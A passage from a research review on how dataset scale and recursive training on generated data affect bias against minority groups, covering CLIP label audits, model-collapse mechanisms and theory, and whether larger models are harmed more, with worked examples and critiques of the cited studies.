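| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 16 → 1 | 21 → 14 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 9 → 1 | 13 → 21 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 11 → 0 | 7 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

In the large model, the "criminal" label became more common for every group, by 65 points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the small models, it became less common in 15 of the 16 cases. An announcement from the Mozilla Foundation (2024) presents it as a general rule that larger datasets make the label more likely for people of colour, but this did not hold in the small models.

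Still, the small models did not necessarily become fairer. In ViT-B/32, the rate of "criminal" labels fell by 56 points for White men but by only 20 for Black men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. After training on the larger dataset, all three designs labelled Black men "criminal" more often than any other group.

The change in the large model is also more complicated than the table shows. For Black men, "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person", which fell by 65 points, while "human being" rose by about one. The model was already giving most of them an insulting label. Among women, "human being" fell by 15 points for Black women, 41 for Latina women and 56 for White women. White women, who are unlikely to be a minority in the data, had the largest drop of any group.

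The exact numbers don't merit much weight, for several reasons. The models had to choose among eight labels, only one of which described a person neutrally, and Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results. Their summaries also disagree about Black women in ViT-B/16. One shows the "criminal" label falling by 11 points and another shows it rising by about 10, possibly because they include different saved versions of the model. And because the test included only one large design, it can't establish that size was the reason the large model's results moved in the opposite direction.

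The comparison can't isolate the amount of data either. LAION-400M's developers discarded pairs whose picture and caption had a similarity score below 0.3, but they lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the later, larger dataset. Details of training such as the batch size may also have differed. Birhane and colleagues attribute the harm directly to dataset scaling, which this comparison can't establish. Still, developers who want more data often have to lower their standards, so the combined effect matters in practice.

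Other evidence supports the same conclusion but has similar limits. The 2023 audit reported that the share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. Those figures match the ones for ViT-L/14 in the later paper, so they are not independent confirmation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a separate audit in which moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B doubled the gender skew of CLIP models and significantly increased their race skew. That audit compared the same two datasets, so it has the same problem of changed standards.

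A more general explanation is that models with more data learn people's prejudices more accurately. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. The larger a model's training dataset, the more the structure of its judgements resembled the structure of people's judgements. They also found such biases in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to interpret prompts. If this explanation is right, the stereotypes come from the same improvement in learning that makes a model more accurate on other things, and adding more of the same data won't remove them.

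### Improvement by whose measure?

Nearly all the tests so far apply one measure to everybody. In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Fernando Diaz and Michael Madaio argue that this can make a model seem to improve for people it serves no better. They point out that an evaluation reflects the people whose data it contains. As a system gains data and users, it involves more communities, which may want different things from it. This raises the risk that the developers' chosen measure conflicts with what some community values.

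This is different from the usual concern about worst-group error, which compares groups on a single measure. Diaz and Madaio suggest looking at the worst-served community by its own standard:

worst-case quality = min over g of Q_g(model)

where Q_g is the measure that community g would choose. In India, for example, unfair treatment often follows caste and religion, while many popular fairness measures draw on American anti-discrimination law. A model could improve steadily on an American test without treating lower castes any better.

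A benchmark with pictures from many countries can still fail to detect that a model performs worse for some groups. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between English-only and worldwide training on a benchmark with pictures from regions speaking 36 languages, when the captions were in English. Tourists appeared to have taken most of its pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world showed cars. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have concluded that restricting training to English did no harm.

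The argument is conceptual, however, and Diaz and Madaio ran no experiment. Its last step is the weakest. More communities create more opportunities for disagreement, but a larger dataset could still improve a model by every community's standard, perhaps by teaching it to respond differently to different people. The step about growing numbers of communities also applies mainly to products that are gaining users, since laboratory evaluations, as Diaz and Madaio acknowledge, normally use a fixed set of test data. They cite Birhane and colleagues, whose work has the limits described above, as evidence that larger datasets do harm.

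Researchers could test the argument directly by asking several communities to write their own measures, training the same model on larger and larger datasets, and plotting a separate curve for each community. The argument would gain strong support if one community's curve fell while the standard measure rose.

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a small scale in *Harm is not Universal*. They worked with disability experts to write guidelines on harmful pictures of people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. Examples include showing an adult with dwarfism as a child, or a blind person in a blindfold. The experts then labelled 1,200 AI-generated pictures of each group. Existing safety detectors had classified all of these as safe, but about 38% of the dwarfism pictures and 32% of the blindness pictures broke the guidelines.

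Xu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on growing numbers of labelled pictures and measured each detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful pictures it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. For dwarfism, the best small model scored 0.59 with 40 training examples and above 0.8 with 600. For blindness, the best score with 90 examples was 0.48, while a detector that flagged every picture would have scored about 0.49. Comparable amounts of extra data improved the blindness score very little.

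More data therefore improved detection a great deal for dwarfism and hardly at all for blindness, though it didn't make detection noticeably worse for either. The experiment covers only two groups and a few hundred fine-tuning examples, and the training pictures were synthetic, although people had labelled them. It also doesn't establish why the results differed. The labels for blindness were less consistent, which may be one reason. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement about which pictures were unsafe was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. Another possible reason is that the harms in the blindness pictures were more varied. If those are the reasons, clearer guidelines and examples of the rarer harms would probably help blind people more than just adding pictures.

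## How does training on generated data remove rare cases?

Training on generated data removes rare cases partly by chance and partly through a systematic preference for typical output. A model's output is a finite sample, so it may contain few or no examples of a rare group, and the next model has only that sample to learn from. Developers also usually set models to favour likely output, which makes rare cases rarer with each generation. Generating more data makes it less likely that a group is lost by chance, but it doesn't correct the systematic preference.

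In nearly all research on this mechanism, "rare" cases are statistically uncommon items, such as unusual words, numbers or kinds of picture, not social groups. Much of this research studies the harshest regime, "replace", in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. In the milder "accumulate" regime, each generation's data is added to the earlier data.

### Three sources of error

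Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations of models. The main one comes from finite sampling. A limited dataset differs slightly from the distribution it was drawn from, and the difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

A model can also lose rare cases because its expressive power is limited. Suppose 95% of a dataset's examples score around 0 on some feature and 5% score around 10, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1. About 4.2% of the examples then score above 9. If the model can represent only a single bell curve, the best fit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which puts about 0.02% of its output above 9. The small cluster almost disappears in one generation, even with unlimited training data. Without other sources of error, this loss occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single bell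 curve perfectly. A more flexible model would avoid the error, which is one way that model size could matter.

The remaining source of error is imperfect training. Even with enough data and flexibility, a model may learn the wrong distribution because of how the training procedure searches for a solution or what it rewards. Small flaws can become obvious over several generations. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of face generators, each on the previous one's pictures. A cross-hatched pattern on the faces, possibly a by-product of the network's design, grew stronger with each generation.

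### Losing a group by chance

If a group makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 100 samples, the chance that none of them includes the group is 0.99^100, about 37%. With 1,000 samples, the chance is 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000.

Suppose that every model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly and generates 100 samples to train the next. The first set contains nobody from the group 37% of the time, one person 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. The average is one, so the group's expected share stays at 1% in this and every later generation.

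But a group that reaches zero can't come back, while a group that has grown can still shrink unless it has reached 100%. For the average to stay at 1%, one chain in 100 must end with only this group, and the other 99 must end without it. An average over many chains would therefore show no loss, even though almost every chain had lost the group. Shumailov and colleagues give the general rule that something with probability q eventually vanishes with probability 1 − q.

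This can take a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that

P(still present after k generations) ≥ 1 − exp(−λ/k)

where λ is the number of times the item occurred in the original data. A more exact version of their bound, which closely matched their simulations, gives these approximate chances for a group that starts with 1% of the data:

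| Group's examples at the start | Present after 10 generations | Present after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 of 10,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

A group with ten times as many examples lasts about ten times as long. This kind of loss therefore depends mainly on the group's count rather than its share, so a larger dataset helps even if the share stays the same.

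Chance is therefore unlikely to threaten a large language community. The biggest dataset Wang and colleagues used has about 36 million Telugu examples, and at this rate chance would take tens of millions of generations to remove them. Chance is a greater threat to things that appear only a few times, such as one village's custom or an unusual combination of traits.

A real neural network doesn't copy the frequencies in its data exactly. It may give some probability to a phrase that the data lacks, or too little to one that the data contains. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions they study are almost toy versions of real ones, and their slow rates of collapse assume that each model learns nearly as well as possible.

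### Losing a group systematically

A language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the model raises every option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower one favours the likelier options. With only two groups, the effect on a group with share p is

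p_new / (1 − p_new) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A group with a 10% share has odds of 1 to 9. At a temperature of 0.8, the exponent is 1.25 and the odds fall to about 1 to 15.6, which is a share of 6.0%. If the next model learns that share perfectly and also samples at 0.8, the group shrinks again:

| | 10% group | 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| After one generation | 6.0% | 0.32% |
| After two | 3.1% | 0.08% |
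| After three | 1.4% | 0.01% |

The smaller group loses a larger fraction of its share. After three generations it has about an eightieth of its original share, while the larger group has about a seventh. Unlike losses from chance, these losses occur in every chain, even with a trillion samples per generation. The same arithmetic applies when raters slightly prefer familiar answers, because that preference also raises probabilities to a power above 1.

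Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely options altogether. At 0.95, the model keeps only the most likely options that together reach 95% of the probability. A 10% group survives because the majority's 90% isn't enough. But if the model also samples at a temperature of 0.8, the group's share falls to 3.1% in the second generation. The majority then has more than 95%, so top-p immediately removes the group.

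Both examples treat group membership as a single choice. That is roughly accurate for a pronoun in a story, but most descriptions of people depend on many words, so the loss could be larger or smaller than in these examples.

Image generators have similar settings, which make pictures look better but less varied. Alemohammad and colleagues describe these settings with one number, λ (unrelated to the count above), which is 1 for unbiased sampling and 0 when the model produces only its most typical output. In their simplest case, the data follow a bell curve and the model samples with λ times the variance it has learned. If λ is 0.7, the variance after five generations is 0.7^5, or about 17% of the original. Cases at least two standard deviations above the average in the original data then fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in two million, assuming samples large enough to rule out chance.

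For pictures, Alemohammad and colleagues measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look real, and recall, the share of the variety in real pictures that the generator covers. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) illustrates the difference with clusters of points. A generator that covers four of five real clusters and adds none of its own has perfect precision but a recall of 0.8.

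They ran chains of models on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits. With unbiased sampling, precision and recall both fell over five generations. With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits), precision improved but recall fell faster. They did not track any social group among the faces.

In a longer run with biased sampling, the digits were still realistic after ten generations, but the generator produced essentially one version of each digit. It could still produce a 7 on request because it received the desired digit as an input, but its 7s all looked much the same. Similarly, a group could keep its full share of the generated pictures while the model showed only one type of person from that group.

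*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) found a similar effect in text by training a language model repeatedly on its own answers. Over the generations, more of the answers were correct, but they became more alike, as measured by how many characters would have to change to turn one answer into another. Fresh data slowed this loss of variety but did not stop it.

### The language experiment by Shumailov and colleagues

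Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset. They repeated the process over several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

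Perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 when later training used none of the original data. The paper also reports a perplexity of 34 for the model trained on real text, so the starting point is unclear. Performance fell only slightly when later training included a random 10% of the original data.

The best-known example in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Such repetition was common, and penalising it doubled the models' perplexity.

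Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that the original model would almost never have produced. Common text and new errors were therefore replacing the rare text in the real articles. A simple measure of variety could fail to detect this loss, because errors also make output more varied.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of picking words at random. This method would favour common phrases even with an unlimited dataset. The experiment therefore shows that a chain of models can degrade under these conditions, but it can't separate the damage caused by chance in finite sampling from the damage caused by beam search's preference for likely text.

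### How a missing tail changes the scaling law

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how scaling laws change when generated data lacks rare items. They assume the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. The items could be words, whose frequencies roughly follow this pattern, or facts or skills. Their simplest model is a pure memoriser, which gets an item right only if the item was in its training data.

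If the data comes from a generator that produces only the k most common items, the memoriser's error on real data is roughly

E ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

where T is the number of training examples. The first term is the ordinary scaling law, and the second is a floor that more generated data can't lower.

Suppose β is 1.5, k is 1,000 and the formula's omitted constants are all 1. A model trained on about 32,000 examples has an error of 3.2% if the examples are real and 6.3% if they are generated. With a thousand times as many examples, the error falls to 0.3% for real data but only to 3.5% for generated data.

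The 3.2% floor is roughly the total probability of the items the generator never produces. With enough data, the memoriser gets almost every common item right and every missing item wrong, yet its average accuracy is nearly 97%.

The cutoff needn't come from a setting such as top-p. A generator that has learned from T₀ real examples will have seen only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items. For a million examples and a β of 1.5, that is about 10,000 items. A low temperature does something milder, thinning the tail without cutting it off, so that learning continues but more slowly. At a temperature of 0.8, tenfold more data would cut the error by about 46% in this example, compared with 54% for real data. (Dohmatob and colleagues describe a thinner tail as having a smaller exponent, but a thinner tail needs a larger one, and their own formula gives slower learning only in that case.)

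Each further generation adds to the loss. After n generations that each train on T₀ examples, the error of the final model is roughly

E ≈ T^(−c) + n · T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

If all the datasets are the same size, the error after ten generations of training on generated data is about 11 times what it would be with real data. If the earlier datasets are much larger than the final one, the extra error may be negligible.

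Dohmatob and colleagues trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For random pairs, the answer is 1 about 61% of the time and 10 only about 0.6% of the time. A model trained on another model's answers failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. The rare cases were numbers, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

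They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The model wrote the last quarter of each passage with temperature and top-p both set to 0.9, and the next model trained on what it wrote. The first generated dataset was still useful, but the second was much less so. Mixing in 2% real text significantly reduced the damage.

In the memoriser theory, even a small proportion of real data eventually removes the error floor, but only once the training set is large. In the earlier example, with 2% real data, the error would start falling again only after around 1.6 million examples. Adding real data only from the tail also works if that data starts just past the cutoff. If it covers only much rarer items, the items in between are still missing and the floor remains.

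### Filters that discard rare cases

Developers often try to prevent collapse by keeping only the best generated examples. Whether this works depends on what they compare the examples with. A filter may reject good examples of things its training data covers poorly, as with the CLIP filter that hurt results on cultural tests.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that cannot pool their records. Each organisation selects the generated examples that most resemble its own data. For example, if a hospital has few elderly patients, its filter may reject realistic records of elderly people as errors.

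The first case analysed is a bell curve under the accumulate regime. With 100 samples per generation and no selection, its variance settles at an average of about 98% of the original. If the filter always keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks towards zero, even though all the old data remains in the training set. It falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of generations and ψ is a positive number that depends on the filter. The proof assumes the chain starts reasonably close to the target.

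Their image experiments also used an accumulated pool, but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it. In every round, they generated four times as many pictures as they kept. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a filter that preferred pictures close to the average airplane. The training data quickly lost variety and collapsed towards airplanes.

In a broader test, they divided the real pictures unevenly among ten parties and selected generated pictures by comparison with these skewed collections. After ten rounds, recall was as follows:

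| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to cluster centres | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the overall spread | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, all three filters left less variety than random selection. On STL-10 they left as much or slightly more, and on CelebA's faces they left much more. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a biased filter preserves their basic characteristics. A biased filter can evidently cause collapse, but it doesn't always do worse than no filter. The groups at risk in these tests were classes of picture. CelebA does show people, but we can't tell from the recall score which people the models stopped producing.

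### Forecasting the loss from one generation

Running a long chain of models for every possible mix of data takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to predict the result from single rounds of training. They trained many separate models on datasets with different numbers of examples from a rare mode (a cluster of similar examples) and recorded how often each model produced examples from that mode. From this they calculated the probability that the number of rare examples would change from one count to another in a single round, then combined these probabilities over six rounds.

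Zhang and colleagues tested the forecasts on small pictures of clothing, in which T-shirts were the common kind and bags were the rare kind, making up 20% of the real data. Each round used 128 pictures, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. A chain failed if the share of typical bags ended below half its real level. A bag counted as typical if a classifier recognised it at least as well as the median real bag. In some chains, they added random noise to the generated pictures before reusing them.

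| Real pictures per round | Noise | Chains that failed | Forecast | Forecast if models only copied proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The last column shows the results expected if each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, as in the example of the 1% group. Chains failed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as often as expected. This suggests that chance explains only part of the loss, and that the models' errors in learning rare examples add a good deal to it. However, the datasets were tiny, and the study tested only one pair of picture classes.

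The method also worked for nine of ten kinds of model trained on points in a plane, where the rare mode was a small cluster. Average errors for those nine were between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The exception was a standard version of DDIM, a way of sampling from image generators, with an average error of 16.4 points. DDIM's output drifted further from the real data in each round, and a single round of training was not enough to detect this.

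In the chains with 72 real pictures and added noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds. But typical bags had fallen to 57% of their real share, compared with 82% without noise. The overall proportion of bags hid this loss because the noise had made some T-shirts look enough like bags to count as bags, while making many good bags less recognisable.

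## Are larger models harmed more by generated data?

In some experiments, generated data harms larger models more than smaller ones, and a mathematical theory predicts this when the training set is large compared with the model. The larger model can still end up with the lower error, because its error is often much lower to begin with. Claim 4 is about minority groups, but the theory and the experiments that compare model sizes deal with average performance.

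### A floor that more data can't lower

The theory comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which studies a generator that produces the right mix of inputs but labels them using a slightly wrong rule. Their earlier paper, *A Tale of Tails*, studied generators that never produce some rare items.

Each input x is a list of d numbers, called features. In real data, a rule w₁ gives every feature a weight, and the label is the weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Synthetic data follows a different rule, w₂. A share p₂ of the n training examples is synthetic, and the test uses only real data. The mismatch between the rules is

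c² = average of (w₂·x − w₁·x)²

where w·x is the weighted sum. If c² is 0, the synthetic labels are as good as real ones.

Suppose a simple linear model chooses the weights that minimise its average squared error on all the training data. It has no way to tell the two sources apart, so with plenty of data it settles on a compromise:

learned rule ≈ (1 − p₂)·w₁ + p₂·w₂ = w₁ + p₂·(w₂ − w₁)

Its answers are therefore off by p₂ times the difference between the rules, which adds p₂²c² to the average squared error. Noise in the labels adds the ordinary error of learning from a limited sample, which is about σ²d/n. Together these give

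test error ≈ σ²d/n + p₂²c²

With σ² and c² both equal to 1, the results are:

| d/n | All real data | 10% synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

With 10% synthetic data, the error never falls below 0.01, no matter how much data the developer adds in the same proportions. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse.

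In *A Tale of Tails*, adding a little real data eventually removed the error floor because no synthetic example conflicted with the real data. The floor remains in the newer theory because the synthetic examples keep conflicting with the real ones.

According to the abstract, one synthetic example per thousand can be enough to stop larger training sets from helping. That is true in the long run, but the harm may be tiny by the time improvement stops, because the error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share. At one in a thousand, the floor is only a millionth of c². In the example above, the ordinary error would not fall to that level until the developer had a million examples for every feature.

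Developers who know which examples are synthetic can give them less weight. But Dohmatob and colleagues show that the best weight approaches zero as data becomes plentiful, which amounts to discarding them. They also tested repeatedly retraining the generator on a mix of real data and its own output. Error fell at the normal rate as data grew, but training on only the real data in the mix gave better results.

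### How the size of the model matters

To study size, Dohmatob and colleagues use a model that first turns the d features into m random mixtures and then learns one weight for each mixture. The mixtures stay fixed, so the width m is the number of learned parameters. Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of their Waterbirds classifier in much the same way. The test error now has three parts:

test error ≈ B + V + ζ

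B (bias) is the error from failing to capture the true rule, V (variance) is the error from noise in the labels, and ζ is the error from the mismatch between synthetic and real labels. ζ is zero when there is no synthetic data or when the synthetic labels are perfect.

The effect of width is easiest to see when all the features vary equally and independently, m is no larger than d, and there is far more data than either. A model of width m can then capture, on average, a fraction m/d of any rule, whether the rule is right or wrong. If r² is the average squared size of the true answers, the error is about

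(1 − m/d)·r² + (m/d)·p₂²c²

Widening the model shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With r² and c² equal to 1 and half the data synthetic:

| Width | Error with real data | Error with half synthetic | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of d | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Equal to d | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The synthetic data harms the wider model four times as much as the narrow one, but the wider model's final error is less than a third as large. Widening the model would raise the total error only if the false part of the compromise were larger than the truth (p₂²c² > r²).

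This calculation ignores what happens when m is close to n. This kind of model reaches its interpolation threshold at m = n, where only one setting of the weights fits every training example. Fitting noisy and contradictory labels exactly can require very large weights, so without a penalty on large weights, all three parts of the error rise sharply. As m grows past n, training can pick a fit with smaller weights, and the error falls again. This second fall after a peak is called double descent.

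The theory's predictions about size are therefore clearest in terms of m/n:

- When m/n is below 1, a larger model generally suffers more from the mismatch, and the harm peaks as m/n approaches 1.
- When m/n is above 1, enlarging the model further softens the harm without removing it.

*Strong Model Collapse* is easy to misread on this point because it uses "beyond the interpolation threshold" in two opposite senses. In the abstract, the phrase means that the model is large enough for m/n to exceed 1, where larger models may soften the collapse. In the section on language models, it means that the dataset is large enough for m/n to fall below 1, where larger models amplify the collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by summarising the result as larger models making collapse worse below the threshold.

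Large language models are probably on the harmful side during their main training run, because they can't memorise all their training text. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could put them on the other side. The analogy is loose, because a language model learns its internal features as well as the weights on them.

### Tests on digits and children's stories

Dohmatob and colleagues first simulated the random-mixture model with 500 examples and 600 features. When the synthetic labels were accurate, the largest models performed best. As the labels got worse, the best size dropped to an intermediate one. Very small models never performed best, because they did badly even on real data.

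The next tests used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A separate network supplied the synthetic labels, with some noise added. Across synthetic shares from 0.1% to 90%, larger shares made improvement slow and then level off, as the theory predicts.

The comparison of sizes used only synthetic labels. Two-layer networks with widths of 100, 400, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 were trained on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, and the wider networks were harmed more. This fits the theory if m is the width, as it is in the theory, because m/n never exceeded 1. But these networks learned both layers, so they had roughly 80,000 to 8 million parameters, and even the narrowest had more parameters than training pictures. If m is instead the number of parameters, m/n was always above 1, where larger size should help.

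The language test used BabiStories, a collection of stories in words that a three-year-old could understand. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on these stories and used it to generate new ones from the same prompts. They then trained three models, with 12, 18 and 24 layers (124, 166 and 204 million parameters), on only the generated stories.

Up to about 10 billion training tokens, the larger models had lower loss on a separate test set of stories. Beyond about 30 billion, the smaller models had lower loss and overfitted less. This is the paper's most direct evidence for Claim 4, because the larger models went from performing better to performing worse as synthetic training increased.

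Dohmatob and colleagues explain the reversal as a crossing of the interpolation threshold, but a simple count of parameters and tokens doesn't match that explanation. The largest model had about one parameter for every five tokens at 1 billion tokens, and the ratio of parameters to tokens (m/n) fell from there, so it was below 1 throughout. The larger models' early lead doesn't contradict the theory, because a model can be harmed more by generated data and still have the lower error.

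Repetition is another possible cause. The synthetic dataset was ten times the size of BabiStories, which imitates TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens. If BabiStories is similar in size to TinyStories, the synthetic dataset had around 5 billion tokens, and training on 30 billion tokens meant about six passes through it. Larger models might overfit repeated stories sooner, regardless of who or what wrote them. Training the same three models on the original stories for equally long would help separate the two explanations.

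Mixtral, a larger language model, wrote the original BabiStories text, so the experiment compares a stronger generator with a weaker one, not human writing with generated text. In a related test with the 12-layer model, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues expect improvement to level off eventually, but for language this is a prediction.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) objects that the theory depends on stylised models and that the language experiments on collapse are simplistic. In its own, much larger experiments, one round of training on a mix of rephrased and natural text did not degrade performance, but textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns resembling collapse.

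### Large and small models over several rounds

The stories experiment used one round of generated data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared two sizes of Meta's OPT model, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, over ten rounds. Their method was similar to that of Shumailov and colleagues and used no real text after the first round.

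When each model trained alone on its own output, the larger one began with lower perplexity but deteriorated much more in the later rounds. Hodel and West then split the data among 16 copies of each model, pooled what the copies wrote, shuffled it and divided it among them again for the next round. With 16 copies, the larger model had lower perplexity than the smaller one in every round. Over the ten rounds, four copies worked best for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

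They suggest that the effect of training data depends on how it compares with what the model has already learned. Text that is closer to the truth than the model will improve it, text that is further away will damage it, and a larger model absorbs more of either. A model can learn little from its own output, but another model's output may contain something new. They built this hypothesis to explain the results, and it fits the idea that a wider model captures more of any rule, good or bad.

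This result fits the m/n version of the theory less well. The full dataset had only 2.1 million tokens, so the 350-million-parameter model had more than 160 parameters per token. With m/n so far above 1, extra size should have reduced the harm. The models had also been trained on a great deal of real text before the experiment, which the theory doesn't cover.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, come closer to the test that Claim 4 needs, because they gave both sizes a control. They fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 5,000 biomedical questions. In one chain, each model learned from answers written by the previous model. In the control chain, each learned from the original human answers again. They measured how much performance changed between the first model and the fourth, and subtracted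 the change in the control chain:

| Measure | 0.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Disease names matching the reference answer (F1) | −0.092 | −0.144 |
| Chemical names matching the reference answer (F1) | −0.120 | −0.130 |
| Share of names that appear in the supplied text | −0.219 | −0.327 |
| Length of answer, in words | +1.6 | +22.8 |

The larger model lost more on every measure of accuracy, though only slightly more on chemical names. It lost more on disease names in both of the runs averaged here.

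Longer answers may account for part of the difference. The larger model's answers grew from about 42 words to 60, and F1 goes down when an answer includes names that the reference answer doesn't have. An answer could therefore score worse by adding detail, without losing any of the right names. Bhandari and Lingthep describe the effect of size as specific to their set-up. They didn't sort the diseases by how common they are, so they haven't tested for a heavier loss on rare diseases, which would be closer to Claim 4.

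There is also weak evidence that larger models are harmed less. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report that with 30% synthetic data, a 410-million-parameter model lost 38% of its accuracy on maths problems, while a 12-billion-parameter model lost only 16%. However, the larger model lost more in percentage points (4.5 against 3.1), and the paper's tables give inconsistent results for another model.

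Two further studies cover a much wider range of sizes. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories. When newly generated data replaced the earlier data, test loss rose with every round at every size. When it was added to the earlier data, test loss stayed level or fell. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern when fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

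Neither study ranks the model sizes by how much generated data harmed them. But across models that differ in size by a factor of 3,000, keeping or discarding the old data determined whether collapse occurred at all, and any effect of size was smaller.

These results seem to conflict with the error floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, which remains even when real data stays in the mix, largely because the papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a chain avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed if more data stops improving it. The same model can therefore avoid collapse under the first definition and have collapsed under the second.

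### What a minority group would have to lose

The theory doesn't model groups. It assumes that real and synthetic inputs follow the same distribution, so it rules out the loss Claim 3 describes, in which a group becomes rarer. Under this assumption, a minority can do worse than the majority only if the synthetic labels are more wrong for its members. This might happen if a generator wrote accurately about most weddings but got the details of Sikh weddings wrong.

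Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the examples, 10% of each group's examples are synthetic, and c² averages 1 over everybody. Suppose also that the model has enough data and flexibility to learn a separate rule for each group. The floor then depends on where the mismatch lies:

| Location of the mismatch | Majority's floor | Minority's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Only in the minority | 0 | 0.200 |
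| Only in the majority | 0.0105 | 0 |

The average error is 0.01 in every row.

Theory gives some reason to expect the mismatch to fall on rare cases. In one version, the generator has learned its rule from a limited, noisy sample, and its typical error in a feature's weight is inversely proportional to that feature's standard deviation. If half the people have one trait and 1% have another, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the typical error in the weight is about five times as large for the rare trait. The resulting squared error for a person with the rare trait is about 25 times that for a person with the common one. Averaged over everyone, the two traits contribute equally to the squared error, because so few people have the rare one.

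Claim 4 also requires a larger model to increase the minority's loss. The main term in ζ multiplies each feature's mismatch by

(s / (s + θ))²

where s is the feature's variance and θ is a number that gets smaller as the model widens, provided data is plentiful. The values of θ below are only illustrative:

| Share of the mismatch absorbed | Narrow model (θ = 0.1) | Wide model (θ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
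| Common feature (s = 1) | 83% | 99.8% |
| Rare feature (s = 0.01) | 0.8% | 83% |

Widening the model greatly increases the harm to people with the rare feature, but barely changes it for people with only common features. In this case, the theory supports Claim 4, that scale worsens the harm from synthetic data, mostly for the minority.

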